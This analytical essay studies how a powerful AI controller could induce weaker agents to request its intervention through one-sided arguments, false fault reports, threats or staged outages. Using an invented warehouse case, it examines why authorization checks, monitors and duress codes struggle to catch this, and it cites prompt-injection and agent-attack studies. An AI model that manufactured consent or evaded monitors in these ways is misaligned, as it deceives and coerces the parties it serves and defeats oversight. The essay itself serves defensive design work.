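# Manufactured consent: when a powerful AI controller induces weaker agents to request its intervention

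## What a request gate is and how a request can be induced

A request gate is a rule, together with the software that enforces it, that blocks a powerful AI system (the controller) from acting inside another agent's domain unless that agent has asked for help. The weaker party, called the inviting agent, may be a person or another AI system. Its domain is whatever it runs for itself, such as a set of machines, a database or a household's accounts, and the line around that domain is its boundary. A request gate can establish that the inviting agent asked for help, but this doesn't show that the agent asked freely. The controller may have talked, tricked or frightened it into asking, or may have caused the trouble that made help necessary.

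### Why make a powerful system wait

The main attraction of a request gate is that the controller needs to know very little about what anyone values. It needs to know where an agent's boundary is and whether the agent has requested intervention, whereas a controller that tries to satisfy an agent's preferences must first learn them, and will act on anything it gets wrong about them. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a post from the online AI safety community, gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without any theory of what it wants. The post quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, whose aim was "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". A related post, *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?*, adds that agents keep more autonomy when they can defend their own boundaries than when an outsider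 does it for them.

An intact boundary provides only a minimum of safety, though. The agent survives and stays in charge, but it may not benefit in any other way. A lot of useful help involves crossing the boundary. In *So I just want to check*, the researcher who writes as davidad gives surgery as the standard example, where a patient may consent to a blade that crosses the boundary of the body. The blade does much the same thing to the skin in an operation as in a stabbing, so the moral difference depends almost entirely on consent. A request gate implements this idea in software and depends on consent in the same way.

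Cloud companies already run a similar system, with human engineers in the controller's place. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a customer whose mailbox has failed opens a support ticket. An engineer who needs to see the customer's content files an access request that names the ticket, the service and the expected duration. A Microsoft manager and then a person chosen by the customer must approve it. The request lapses after 12 hours without an answer. If approved, access lasts at most four hours, and an audit log records what the engineer does. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes cryptographically signed requests that the customer can revoke at any time. According to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*, the customer also picks the expiry date, and access ends early if the support case closes.

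In these products, the stronger party asks for entry and the weaker party approves, whereas in a strict request gate the weaker party makes the request. But the Microsoft procedure usually starts with a customer's ticket, which narrows the difference.

### One intervention from start to finish

In an invented case, a warehouse agent, itself an AI system, runs one building's conveyors, sorting robots, stock database and the local network that connects them. A more capable AI system, the network controller, runs the regional network that the warehouse and forty other sites depend on. The controller divides the bandwidth among the sites and has far more knowledge of network faults than the warehouse agent. It may enter the warehouse's systems only if the warehouse agent requests it.

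The request takes the form of a capability, which in computer security is an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits a stated use of it. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for teams of AI agents, explains that ordinary identity tokens establish who the holder is, while a capability also sets what the holder may do. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* traces the link between capabilities and boundaries to Mark Miller's work on the object-capability model, in which only the processes that ought to read or change a resource have permission to do so.

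An intervention then runs as follows.

1. The warehouse's barcode scanners start to drop their connections, and the warehouse agent cannot find the cause. It writes a capability that lets the network controller read and change the settings of the scanner router, and nothing else, in one session within the next twenty minutes. It signs the capability with its private key.
2. The controller presents the capability to the gate, a separate program that sits in front of the warehouse's systems. The gate runs the authorization check: is the request genuine, current, within scope, and from someone entitled to make it?
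3. The controller changes the router settings. If it tried to open the stock database as well, the gate would refuse, because the capability does not cover the database.
4. A log records the request, the gate's decision and each operation.
5. After twenty minutes the capability expires. Any further repair needs a new request.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) already implements most of this for AI agents that use software tools. Its tokens name the agent, the action, the resource, the session and a declared purpose, along with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A sample banking rule issues a token for one payment that expires after thirty seconds. The gateway confirms that the token has not expired or been revoked, that calls remain, and that the agent and the requested operation match those named in the token. The system creates the audit record in the same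 step as the decision and puts the record's identifier in the token before signing it. If an agent passes part of a job to a helper, the helper's token must keep the same action and resource, may not have a longer life or a larger budget, and must allow strictly fewer further hand-overs. Verification took about 80 microseconds at the median, so speed is not a good reason to omit it.

In AgentCap, unlike in the warehouse, a policy engine issues the tokens under rules that people wrote beforehand, and the agent only proposes actions. Other designs come closer to having the agent sign the invitation itself. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a user signs a time-limited grant that gives a particular agent access to particular services, with quotas. In *AIP* (2026), the person or system that starts a chain of delegation signs a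 first block that sets the scope, spending ceiling and expiry, and everyone further down the chain can only narrow these limits.

A gate that checks only a request's signature and expiry date can still allow actions that were not authorized. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with authority to buy one item, which hands the task to two purchasing agents. Each has a valid permission to buy one, so together they buy two. The gate therefore also needs to keep a record of whether the network controller has already used its single session and whether the warehouse agent has withdrawn its request.

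With all this in place, capability checks work well against the problem they address. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested theirs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to redirect its actions. The share of successful attacks fell from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% with the older GPT-4o, on one run per condition. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to change the model's written output, which a tool-call monitor does not cover.

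That leftover category is a small part of the benchmark, but it is important for a request gate. Zhou and Zhang observe that information can influence an agent's decisions without granting any authority, but their main concern is that an agent will mistake a document for an instruction from someone entitled to give one. The network controller doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because it can influence the warehouse agent, which does hold the authority, to sign the request.

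### Four ways to get the same token

An induced request is a valid request that the controller brought about by illegitimate persuasion, deception, coercion or a staged crisis. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the first three for AI agents by how each acts on the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning. Deception introduces false premises. Coercion threatens and imposes costs so that the target complies to avoid them. A staged crisis instead changes the target's circumstances, and the target's reasoning may be sound throughout.

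Suppose the network controller wants access to the scanner router for its own purposes. It might begin with a one-sided argument, telling the warehouse agent that routers of this model often fail in their third year, that it has repaired eleven of them this month, and that the work takes ten minutes. All of this is true, but the controller leaves out that a restart, which the warehouse agent could do alone, clears the fault nine times in ten, and the agent asks for the repair.

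A false fault report is cruder. The scanners work, but the controller claims to have detected corrupted traffic from the router. Smith and colleagues note that a deceiver has to identify what the target cannot independently verify, and the warehouse agent cannot check this claim because it has no view of the regional side of the network. This situation is familiar in commerce. Microsoft states that an access request under the Azure version of Customer Lockbox may follow either a customer's ticket or "a problem identified by Microsoft". An honest provider has good reason to work this way, since it often sees trouble before its customers do, but the party seeking entry can then also be the party reporting the fault.

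The controller could instead threaten to move sites that decline maintenance to the back of the queue for bandwidth from Monday. The warehouse agent estimates how many deliveries it would miss, weighs that against the drawbacks of letting the controller in, and signs the request. Smith and colleagues argue that software can be coerced in this way because an AI agent, whether or not it feels anything, has tasks to complete and tools it depends on, and another agent can put both at risk.

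The controller can also stage a crisis. It halves the warehouse's bandwidth without notice, waits for the scanners to time out, and then offers to help. This may be the hardest of the four methods for the warehouse agent to resist, because almost everything the agent believes is correct. The scanners are failing and the controller can fix them, but the agent doesn't know that the controller caused the failure. In subtler versions, the controller worsens an existing fault or doesn't prevent one it sees coming.

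Emergencies also create reasons to bypass the gate. Google Cloud reserves the right to approve an access request without any action by the customer when it needs to deal with a time-sensitive outage. It logs these cases as auto-approved and disables the exception for some workloads with stricter controls. The exception is sensible when the provider had no part in the outage, but for a controller that can cause outages, it would remove the need for a request.

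A real controller could combine these methods. Smith and colleagues point out that deception and coercion together can create the illusion that the target has no outside option. A warehouse agent would be in roughly that position if the controller throttled it and also falsely told it that a restart would corrupt its stock database.

However the controller induces the request, the gate receives the same capability for the scanner router, good for one session within twenty minutes and bearing the warehouse agent's genuine signature. The log afterwards shows a routine repair. The methods differ in what happens before the agent signs, and the authorization check has no access to that. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) criticise existing consent mechanisms for treating consent as a single event. They worry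 that one approval can set off a string of actions the user never pictured. Induced requests show that treating consent as a single event also misses what led to the approval.

### When influence is legitimate

The controller should still warn weaker agents about problems it notices, even when the warning leads them to request its help. Suppose it notices that a switch will fail by noon and cut off the warehouse, through a fault it did not cause. It tells the warehouse agent, adds that the site's own technician could replace the switch, and attaches no penalty to a refusal. The warehouse agent asks for help because of that message. The controller has caused this request as much as it caused those in the four bad cases, but here the gate is working as it should. A rule against causing requests would forbid such warnings, which are the most useful thing a well-informed system can do for a less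 informed one.

Jenkins and colleagues adopt definitions that help a little. Coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion appeals openly to the person's conscious deliberation, and manipulation covertly undermines that deliberation. They also show that little of this is visible in what an agent does. An AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk may be serving that person, but the same prompt may be exploitative if it is sent mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements. They judge that current frameworks do not yet reliably tell such cases apart.

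The controller might tell the warehouse agent, "Your bandwidth will drop on Monday unless you let me in." This is a warning if the drop would come from congestion the controller can't prevent, and a threat if the controller would cause it. The agent can hardly tell which, because the controller allocates the bandwidth and is also the agent's main source of information about congestion.

One-sided argument is even harder to classify. No warning can include everything, so a more workable standard is that the controller must include whatever it has reason to think would change the agent's decision. By that standard, leaving out the advice about a restart makes the request induced, but leaving out the history of the router's manufacturer does not. Borderline cases will be disputed, and the standard also depends on what the controller knew at the time, which an outsider may be unable to establish.

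### The state of the evidence

No published experiment appears to put a strong controller behind a request gate and measure how often it induces a weaker agent to open it. The closest is the study by Smith and colleagues, but most of its scenarios reverse the roles. In these, an AI agent seeks approval for a flawed proposal from an overseer that can refuse and has a written policy to judge by. The warehouse agent can also refuse, but it depends on the system that is seeking to intervene. The researchers also prompted their models to exert influence, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do unprompted.

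The rest of the evidence comes from neighbouring subjects. Formal theory covers what a check can detect and when a controller gains from an invitation. Economists have used models and experiments to study experts who both diagnose a fault and sell the repair. Besides the experiments with AI agents, there are observations of how deployed AI systems have gone about getting permission. Banks and regulators have records of customers whom fraudsters talked into authorizing payments, and of the waiting periods meant to protect them. Courts and historians have dealt with cases in which a party arranged its own invitation, including some between states. In most of the human cases, the deceiver was a person with limited patience and limited knowledge of the victim, and a capable AI controller might not share those limits.

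## Why an authorization check cannot tell a free request from an induced one

A request gate uses four inputs to decide whether to let the controller in: the token, the inviting agent's public key, the policy on who may ask for what, and the log of earlier requests and decisions. If a free request and an induced one produce the same four inputs, the gate has to treat them alike, however good its cryptography is.

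### The argument

The authorization check can be written as a function *C* that takes a token *t*, a key *k*, a policy *p* and a log *l* and returns "accept" or "reject". Let *h* be the full history behind a request, including everything the controller did and everything the inviting agent believed. The check receives only part of that history, *O*(*h*) = (*t*, *k*, *p*, *l*), so its result is *C*(*O*(*h*)).

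In one history of the warehouse, *h*₁, the scanner router fails by itself, and the warehouse agent reads an accurate diagnosis and signs a capability for one twenty-minute session. In another, *h*₂, the network controller throttles the line and offers to help, and the agent signs a capability with the same contents. The gate observes the same thing in both histories, so it makes the same decision: since *O*(*h*₁) = *O*(*h*₂), *C*(*O*(*h*₁)) = *C*(*O*(*h*₂)). A gate that rejects the second request must therefore also reject the first, which it is meant to accept. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because both requests then have the same chance of acceptance.

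In practice the two kinds of request might differ slightly on average. For example, induced requests might come more often at night. Suppose the probability of every possible pattern in the gate's inputs differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two kinds. Then their acceptance rates also differ by at most 10 points, so a gate that accepts 99% of free requests must accept at least 89% of induced ones. A controller that knows which patterns the gate checks for can narrow the gap further by choosing when to induce a request.

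The argument depends on what the gate receives, which a designer can change, so it doesn't rule out detecting induced requests. *Approval Laundering* (2026), on approvals in AI coding tools, similarly treats any list of consent failures as complete only relative to what the analyst's instruments can observe.

McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, pointed out that cryptographers and lawyers use "non-repudiation" differently. For a cryptographer, it means that a signer cannot later deny a verified signature. The law has long allowed a person to admit that a signature is genuine and still repudiate it because of how someone obtained it. Verification of a digital signature happens after the signing and establishes only that someone used a particular private key. For paper documents, a witness in the room at the signing was a partial remedy, but a request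 gate has no equivalent.

### What someone would need to observe

Evidence of inducement could come from the controller's earlier messages and actions, the inviting agent's reasoning, a private signal from that agent, or the outcome of the intervention, but none of these is easy to use. The false report of corrupted traffic appears in the controller's messages, but the bandwidth cut appears only in the regional network's own records. An observer with both the messages and the records would still have to distinguish a deliberate cut from ordinary congestion.

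An agent's stated reasons may not show whether its request was induced. In the oversight experiments by Smith and colleagues, most of the models that used coercion made explicit threats, including threats to harm a named person. The overseer never gave a threat as its reason for approving, so an auditor who searched the stated reasons for signs of coercion would have found none. Coercion had small and inconsistent effects, however, and some approvals may have had nothing to do with the threats. Deception creates a different difficulty, since a deceived agent can give a sensible account of its decision that rests on a false premise.

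Checking outcomes can expose a controller that uses its session to copy data or break something. It is much less useful against one that halves the bandwidth, enters the router and then restores the bandwidth, because the scanners work again and the repair looks like a success.

### Failures that better authorization can fix

Most other failures of authorization leave a discrepancy between two pieces of data that the gate holds or could be built to hold.

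| Failure | Example in the warehouse | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Someone without the warehouse agent's key writes a request in its name | The signature does not verify |
| Replay | The controller presents yesterday's token | The expiry time, or a record of used tokens |
| Excess scope | The controller opens the stock database during a router session | The token does not cover the database |
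| Confused deputy | An outsider gets a program to use its authority over the router on a target that the outsider chose | The target does not appear in the program's assigned task |
| Mismatch between display and execution | The agent approves a restart, but the command also opens a remote login | The command differs from the one on display |
| Induced request | The controller causes an outage and the agent asks for help | Nothing in the request: every field is as the agent intended |

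A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) recounts the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let users name its output file. A user who named the billing file got the compiler to overwrite it. Capabilities solve this problem because a user who names a file must also hold the right to it.

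Hossen found the same problem in AI agents that operate a web browser while their user is signed in. In all 73 runs without a defence, a short note on a web page led the agents to grant an outsider access to the user's account or send the account's data to an outside address. Even with a written instruction that only the user's task could authorize such a step, 7 of 10 access-grant attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Hossen then moved the check to the online service, which compared each request with the permissions named in the user's task. The agents still followed the note and sent the request in all 70 runs, but the service rejected every one. It accepted all 73 control requests that the task did name.

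This fix works because the service has a statement of what the user wanted, made before the attacker had any influence. At a request gate, the only statement of what the inviting agent wants is the request itself, which the controller may have induced. The warehouse's owner could write a rule in advance, such as "admit the controller only when the scanners have been down for ten minutes", and have the gate test the scanners directly. That would stop the false fault report, but a controller that can take the scanners down could still satisfy the rule by doing so.

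Good technical work also addresses mismatches between what an approver sees and what the system executes. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that converts a proposed action into a standard description containing every detail. The gateway shows the approver a card generated from that description, the approver's phone signs a digest of it, and the gateway then executes only the version it stored. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly requires the decision to act, the protected details and the effects all to be authorized for the same action.

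In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user asks an AI agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they read the agent's description of it, but all refused when they read the card. Across all the attacks, the share they caught rose from 30% with the description to 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Many current products would benefit from this kind of binding, because the action could change after approval in four of the eight approval mechanisms where the researchers could measure this.

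Kodathala and colleagues call independence from the agent "necessary rather than sufficient", since a person can still approve a harmful action that the card describes truthfully. They analyzed their method with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security protocol has a stated property or finds an attack on it. Their main proof assumes that the approver decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation. Without that assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, the real action pays 500 to the attacker, and the approver relies on the description. The guarantee that the person had approved the real payment failed, but the guarantees about the signature still held, because the phone had signed a digest of the real payment.

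The warehouse agent may be harder to protect than this approver, because it can read the card carefully and still go wrong. The card accurately describes what the agent is about to allow ("Router settings, one session, twenty minutes"), but the agent is mistaken about why the session is necessary. A designer could add a field for the reason, and some existing tokens already carry a declared purpose, but a deceived agent would sincerely enter the false reason.

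### Duress codes and fake credentials

Some burglar alarms accept two codes. Both switch off the audible alarm, but one also silently calls the police. Clark and Hengartner's *Panic Passwords* defines such a code as a covert message sent over a channel the coercer can watch. The warehouse agent could have a second signing key that opens the gate as usual and also alerts the building's owner.

A coercer who knows how the two-code scheme works may be able to defeat it. Suppose a robber forces someone to withdraw money, and the cash machine issues marked notes in response to the panic code. The robber can demand a second withdrawal with a different code, and one of the two withdrawals will then produce unmarked notes. Clark and Hengartner propose temporarily locking the account whenever someone uses two different codes in quick succession. That stops a robber who has to leave, but an employer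 or a partner can wait for the lock to end. Like the employer, a network controller can wait, because it will still be allocating the warehouse's bandwidth next month. A silent alarm holds up better against repeated demands, because a single use of the panic code raises it and entering another code doesn't cancel it.

Research on voting provides the strongest formal version of this idea. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2002) defines an election as coercion-resistant if a coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed. In the paper's scheme, each voter receives a secret credential and can create fake ones that look the same. A voter under pressure gives the coercer a fake credential, and votes cast with it don't count. The voter later votes with the real one.

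Their definition is a game in which a hidden coin toss decides whether the voter evades, by handing over a fake credential and casting her own vote, or submits, by handing over the real credential and not voting. The coercer sees the posted ballots and the result, then guesses which she did. The scheme is secure if the coercer guesses at most negligibly better than a coercer in an idealized election who learns only the final tally.

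This protection works only if the voter receives the credential through a channel that the coercer cannot tap, can vote anonymously, and has some time when the coercer is not watching. The coercer must also be uncertain about how other people will vote. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who orders one voter to abstain and knows that the other hundred will vote. If 101 votes are counted, the coercer knows that the voter disobeyed.

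A request gate gives the inviting agent almost none of this cover. The controller needs access to only one router and finds out within seconds whether it has it, with no other requests to obscure the result. A fake capability could lead to a decoy router, but the controller runs the other end of the connection and could test whether real traffic responded to its changes. A duress signal can therefore bring help, but it gives the agent little chance to refuse in secret. The signal must also travel over a route the controller does not run, such as a separate mobile connection, to a gate outside the controller's influence.

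Later work on fake credentials has found problems even in voting. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) reports that the original definition appears to need a correction before any scheme can satisfy it, and that removing invalid ballots may leak information to coercers. The computation needed for counting also grows with the square of the number of ballots, although a newer scheme called Athena makes it proportional to that number. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) called such methods "a partial solution at best", partly because people find them hard to use. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), a study with 150 people in Boston, examined concerns that voters might fail to create a fake credential under pressure or confuse it with the real one, though an AI agent should be less prone to that confusion.

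An agent with a duress key would still have to know that it needed to use it. An agent that believes a false fault report has no reason to signal distress, and neither does one that has heard a one-sided argument or is dealing with an outage it thinks is accidental. Duress codes therefore help only against coercion, and only when the agent recognizes the threat.

### Asking what would have happened without the controller

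Another proposal is to call a request induced if the inviting agent would not have made it without the controller. Let *R*(*c*) equal 1 if the agent makes the request when the controller behaves in way *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *c*₀ be the controller doing nothing. Under this proposal, a request is induced when *R*(*c*) = 1 and *R*(*c*₀) = 0.

This test wrongly flags honest warnings, such as a true report of a failing switch, because the warehouse agent would not have asked for help without them. It also misses requests that follow when a controller foresees a fault and deliberately lets it happen, because the test compares what the controller did with doing nothing, and in this case they are the same.

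A better comparison is with honest conduct, *c*\*, in which the controller causes no faults, warns of those it foresees, tells the agent whatever it has reason to think would change the decision, and attaches no penalty to a refusal. A request is induced if *R*(*c*) = 1 and *R*(*c*\*) = 0. By this test, the warning about the switch does not induce a request, but the one-sided case for a router repair does, because an agent that knew about the restart would have tried restarting first.

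An auditor who had saved an AI agent's state could replay its decision with the controller's message corrected, which nobody can do with a human decision. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the auditor would need many replays and would report how often the agent still asked for help. To correct the message, the auditor would have to know whether a restart would have worked, which the agent did not know. For a staged outage, the auditor would also need to simulate the network without the cut. The test therefore suits a later investigation with access to the controller's records much better than an authorization check that must answer in milliseconds.

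*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a similar formal condition, called judgment integrity, which requires an agent's reasoning to derive from objectives aligned with the user's. The paper states this requirement in terms of "task-irrelevant" perturbations, meaning changes that should not affect the job. A clear example is a line of text hidden in a research paper and addressed to the AI that reviews it. A false report about a router is harder to deal with because it is as relevant to the warehouse agent's task as a true one. Ignoring all such reports would protect the agent from this kind of deception, but it would also make the agent bad at running the warehouse.

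### Monitoring conversations

The gate's operator could instead have a monitor read the conversation between the controller and the inviting agent and raise an alarm when it finds signs of inducement. How useful the alarms are depends heavily on how common induced requests are. Suppose the controller induces 1% of requests, and the monitor detects 90% of those but also raises a false alarm on 5% of free requests. Only about 15% of its alarms would then be correct. These numbers are illustrative, and no one appears to have measured what share of requests are induced.

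Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are then induced and 9,900 are free. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms (90 / 585) are right. Catching every induced request would raise that share only to 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help far more, but it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% before half of the alarms were right.

The models that read cards in the study by Kodathala and colleagues caught 98% of attacks and refused 16% of harmless requests. If 1% of requests were attacks, about 6% of the models' refusals would be correct. If the false refusal rate fell to 2%, which the researchers estimate would happen without the placeholder text, about a third of refusals would be correct. Neither number is a forecast for a request gate. The harmless cases in the study were deliberate near misses, which probably inflated the false refusal rate.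 But the models only had to compare an action with an instruction, and detecting an induced request is harder.

Blocking every flagged request would stop 5.5 wanted repairs for each induced request it prevented. That might be worthwhile if an induced request did severe damage and a late repair did little harm. Otherwise, it is better to have an alarm trigger a simple second check, such as asking the site's technician to examine the scanners.

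Alarms are more informative when counted over many requests than when examined one at a time. In 10,000 requests, an honest controller would set off about 500 alarms, while the controller in the example would set off 585. If the alarms are independent, the total would usually vary by only about 22 in either direction by chance, so an excess of 85 would be good grounds for investigating the controller, even though most of the individual alarms are false. This method requires an accurate false-alarm rate from a controller known to be honest, and it can't catch a controller that needs only one induced request.

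A conversation monitor also has no message to check when the controller cuts the bandwidth without comment, and it may miss a misleading argument if every sentence in it is true. The assumed 90% detection rate might hold for tactics that the monitor's designers had tried, but be much lower for a controller that had learned what the monitor flags.

### What audit logs can add

An investigator who suspects a staged crisis needs the history of the warehouse's bandwidth as well as the gate's log, and the controller keeps that history. Jenkins and colleagues note that another party may hold the logs needed to oversee an AI agent, and that audit trails achieve little unless they connect to someone with the responsibility and power to act. Cryptography can reveal later changes to a log entry, but not an event the controller never recorded.

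An independent meter on the warehouse's line would be a cheap improvement. It might show that the bandwidth fell by half at 9:02, four minutes before the agent asked for help. That would establish the order of events but not the controller's purpose, because congestion could cause the same drop.

Patterns over time can be stronger evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies sequences of actions that are each permitted but together do something the user forbade. Approving the actions one at a time misses the problem, and a reviewer with a complete log will find it only if willing to piece the sequence together. The paper proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which organizes the same evidence around the consequence of the action awaiting approval. A request gate could similarly show, next to each new request, what the controller had recently done to that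 site. One repair after a loss of bandwidth looks routine, but five in a month, each within an hour of a cut by the controller, would warrant an explanation.

More extensive logs also create a privacy risk when the inviting agent is a person. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can become surveillance. A full transcript of what a patient told a medical AI before consenting to its help would be valuable evidence about that consent, but it would also be very sensitive. They suggest restricting access by role and setting retention rules that separate routine conversation from material a regulator might need.

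## Whether persuasion crosses a boundary

An authorization check cannot catch an induced request, so a designer might try to use the theory of boundaries to forbid the inducement itself. If a controller must never cross the warehouse agent's boundary without permission, and persuading or deceiving the agent counts as crossing it, then the controller would break the rule before any request reached the check. Whether such influence counts depends on how one defines a boundary, and the most exact definition available treats a lie and an honest report alike.

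### Critch's definition

Andrew Critch set out that definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, fences and national borders. A comment of his that Chris Lakin collected under the pen name Chipmonk adds the firewall around a local network. Critch divides the state of the world into four parts, which in the warehouse would be roughly these:

- the viscera, *V*: the agent's model, its memory and the stock database
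- the passive boundary, *P*: incoming messages, sensor readings and the traffic that arrives on the regional line
- the active boundary, *A*: outgoing messages, commands and signed capabilities
- the environment, *E*: everything else, including the network controller.

Critch calls *A* and *P* together an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. This one is directed because influence enters through *P* and leaves through *A*, and approximate because real boundaries leak. Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration, as a conditional mutual information:

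*I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

The formula compares two predictions of the agent's next internal state and output. One uses only the agent's current internal state, outputs and inputs, while the other also uses the state of the outside world. Infiltration is how much the second prediction improves on the first, averaged over time or taken at its maximum.

Suppose the network controller tosses a fair coin and writes the result into a cell of the warehouse agent's memory, bypassing its inputs. An observer who knows everything else about the agent still needs to know the toss to predict that cell, so the infiltration is one bit. If the controller instead sends the result as a message, the message is already part of *P*, so knowing the toss adds nothing to the prediction and the infiltration is zero.

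The same reasoning applies to a false fault report. The agent's next state depends on the words it received, so once those are known, whether the router was really sending corrupted traffic doesn't help predict that state. The same is true of a threat, which also reaches the agent as words. Even the staged outage has zero infiltration, because the loss of bandwidth reaches the agent through its normal traffic line. All four routes to an induced request use the agent's ordinary inputs, and infiltration measures only influence that bypasses them.

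Another part of Critch's definition gives some protection. The system must follow a decision rule, a function that takes *V*, *A* and *P* and returns probabilities for the next *V* and *A*, and its decisions must not make that rule an inaccurate description of it later. If the controller persuaded the warehouse agent to hand over control of its own memory, the old rule would soon stop describing the agent, and the agent would fail this requirement. After an induced router repair, however, the agent goes on deciding much as before.

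Critch gives the example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule then opens Bailey's membrane, something has crossed a boundary without violating it. Taken literally, this standard would mean that the network controller doesn't violate the warehouse agent's boundary either, since the agent's signature is an output of its decision rule whatever came before it. Critch probably wants a stricter standard, because he praises the account of autonomy in the Belmont Report, the American ethics code for research on people. That code requires consent to be free of coercion and undue influence, but Critch's mathematics does not yet include either condition.

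### Why speech is hard to classify

A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised a biological version of the problem. Viruses often enter a cell without breaking its membrane because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The commenter could not distinguish the two cases without referring to what the cell would prefer, and the theory was supposed to do without preferences.

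In the same discussion, another commenter asked which of seven acts would "pierce" a person's boundary. Davidad (David Dalrymple) answered with a test based on prediction. It compares the errors of a simple model, in which all influence on a person passes through the boundary, with those of the best model that uses the same variables but lets influence bypass the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simple model do worse, relative to the other model, than it would have done without the action.

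Distracting someone by speaking is probably not a piercing on this test, because the simple model already expects people to take in information through their senses. A sound that damages the listener would be a piercing, and so would certain stimuli far outside the range people normally encounter. Davidad said it is "definitely not" a piercing to offer someone a bad trade knowing they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen, since the offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it. If the person making the offer had also shown them the advertisement, his answer was "maybe". He thought familiar kinds of advertising were already pretty bad even though they fit the model, and he called this "a weak point" of the concept.

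By these answers, the one-sided argument for a router repair does not cross the warehouse agent's boundary, because sales staff make arguments like it every day. Davidad doesn't discuss false reports or threats in his replies, but his test would probably allow both, since they are familiar too. The test would be more likely to catch a message unlike anything the agent normally receives, such as a meaningless string of characters optimized to make a language model misbehave.

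A staged crisis could pierce a boundary or leave it intact. Davidad thought that destroying all of someone's food sources was almost surely not a piercing, but that enclosing an occupied house in concrete probably was, because the model of a typical person includes the ability to walk to the next street. Halving the warehouse's bandwidth resembles destroying the food sources. Cutting the line completely is closer to the concrete, since the agent's outgoing messages would stop having the effects that the model predicts. A controller that foresees a fault and does nothing resembles someone who withholds a cure from a dying person, which davidad said was "definitely not" a piercing either.

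Davidad did not conclude that any of this was acceptable. He wanted an AI system to have some positive duties, such as providing clean water and food, alongside the rule against piercing. He also asked for further criteria against psychological harm, including what he called superpersuasion. One candidate was a formal criterion for deception, credited to the writer Mariven. Davidad noted that this criterion requires modeling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he considered not entirely accurate. It also gives up much of the appeal of boundaries, because the controller or its overseer would again need a theory of what goes on inside the agent.

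### Forbidding the controller to communicate

Davidad's other suggestion, from January 2024, doesn't require such a theory. It would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Supervisory AI systems of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would examine each action a superhuman system proposed and reject it if they could interpret it as a message with any real content.

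If the ban also covered cases where the weaker party is an AI system, it would stop the one-sided argument, the false fault report and any threat the network controller put into words. It would also stop the honest warning about the failing switch, so the warehouse would go offline because of a fault the controller had foreseen. After a genuine request, the controller could not ask which scanners were affected or advise the agent to try a restart first.

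A designer could relax the ban by permitting a fixed set of signals, such as "switch fault at this site". This would weaken persuasion a good deal, because a short code leaves no room for a clever argument, but it would do little to prevent lying. If the warehouse agent asks for help whenever the alarm sounds, the controller can get a request at any time by sounding it.

The ban doesn't cover staged outages, because the controller can cut bandwidth without saying anything, and it only partly covers threats. Suppose bandwidth drops for a week at every site that declines maintenance. The forty other sites will soon see the connection, although the controller has sent them no message. A supervisor might recognize a message in the whole pattern, though any single drop would look like ordinary congestion. But the controller's job is to allocate bandwidth, and the supervisor cannot reject every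 allocation from which a site might draw a conclusion.

One commenter replied that the ban was "probably not on the table", since states and advertisers already used AI systems to influence people and had strong reasons to continue. That is a serious objection to a general ban, but a weaker one for a regional network. The network's operator doesn't need its controller to hold conversations, and could have human engineers or a separate monitoring system send the warnings. The warehouse would then depend on the quality of their warnings.

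Davidad has since put more weight on the character of the AI system and the skill of the person using it. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he considered current AI agents that could also talk nine people in ten into most actions within five minutes. He thought this ability would be good to have, but only with a matching increase in robust morality, and he put the chance that it would give a decisive strategic advantage at 20–60%. His answer reflects a more hopeful view of AI in general, which he explained to an interviewer called Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*.

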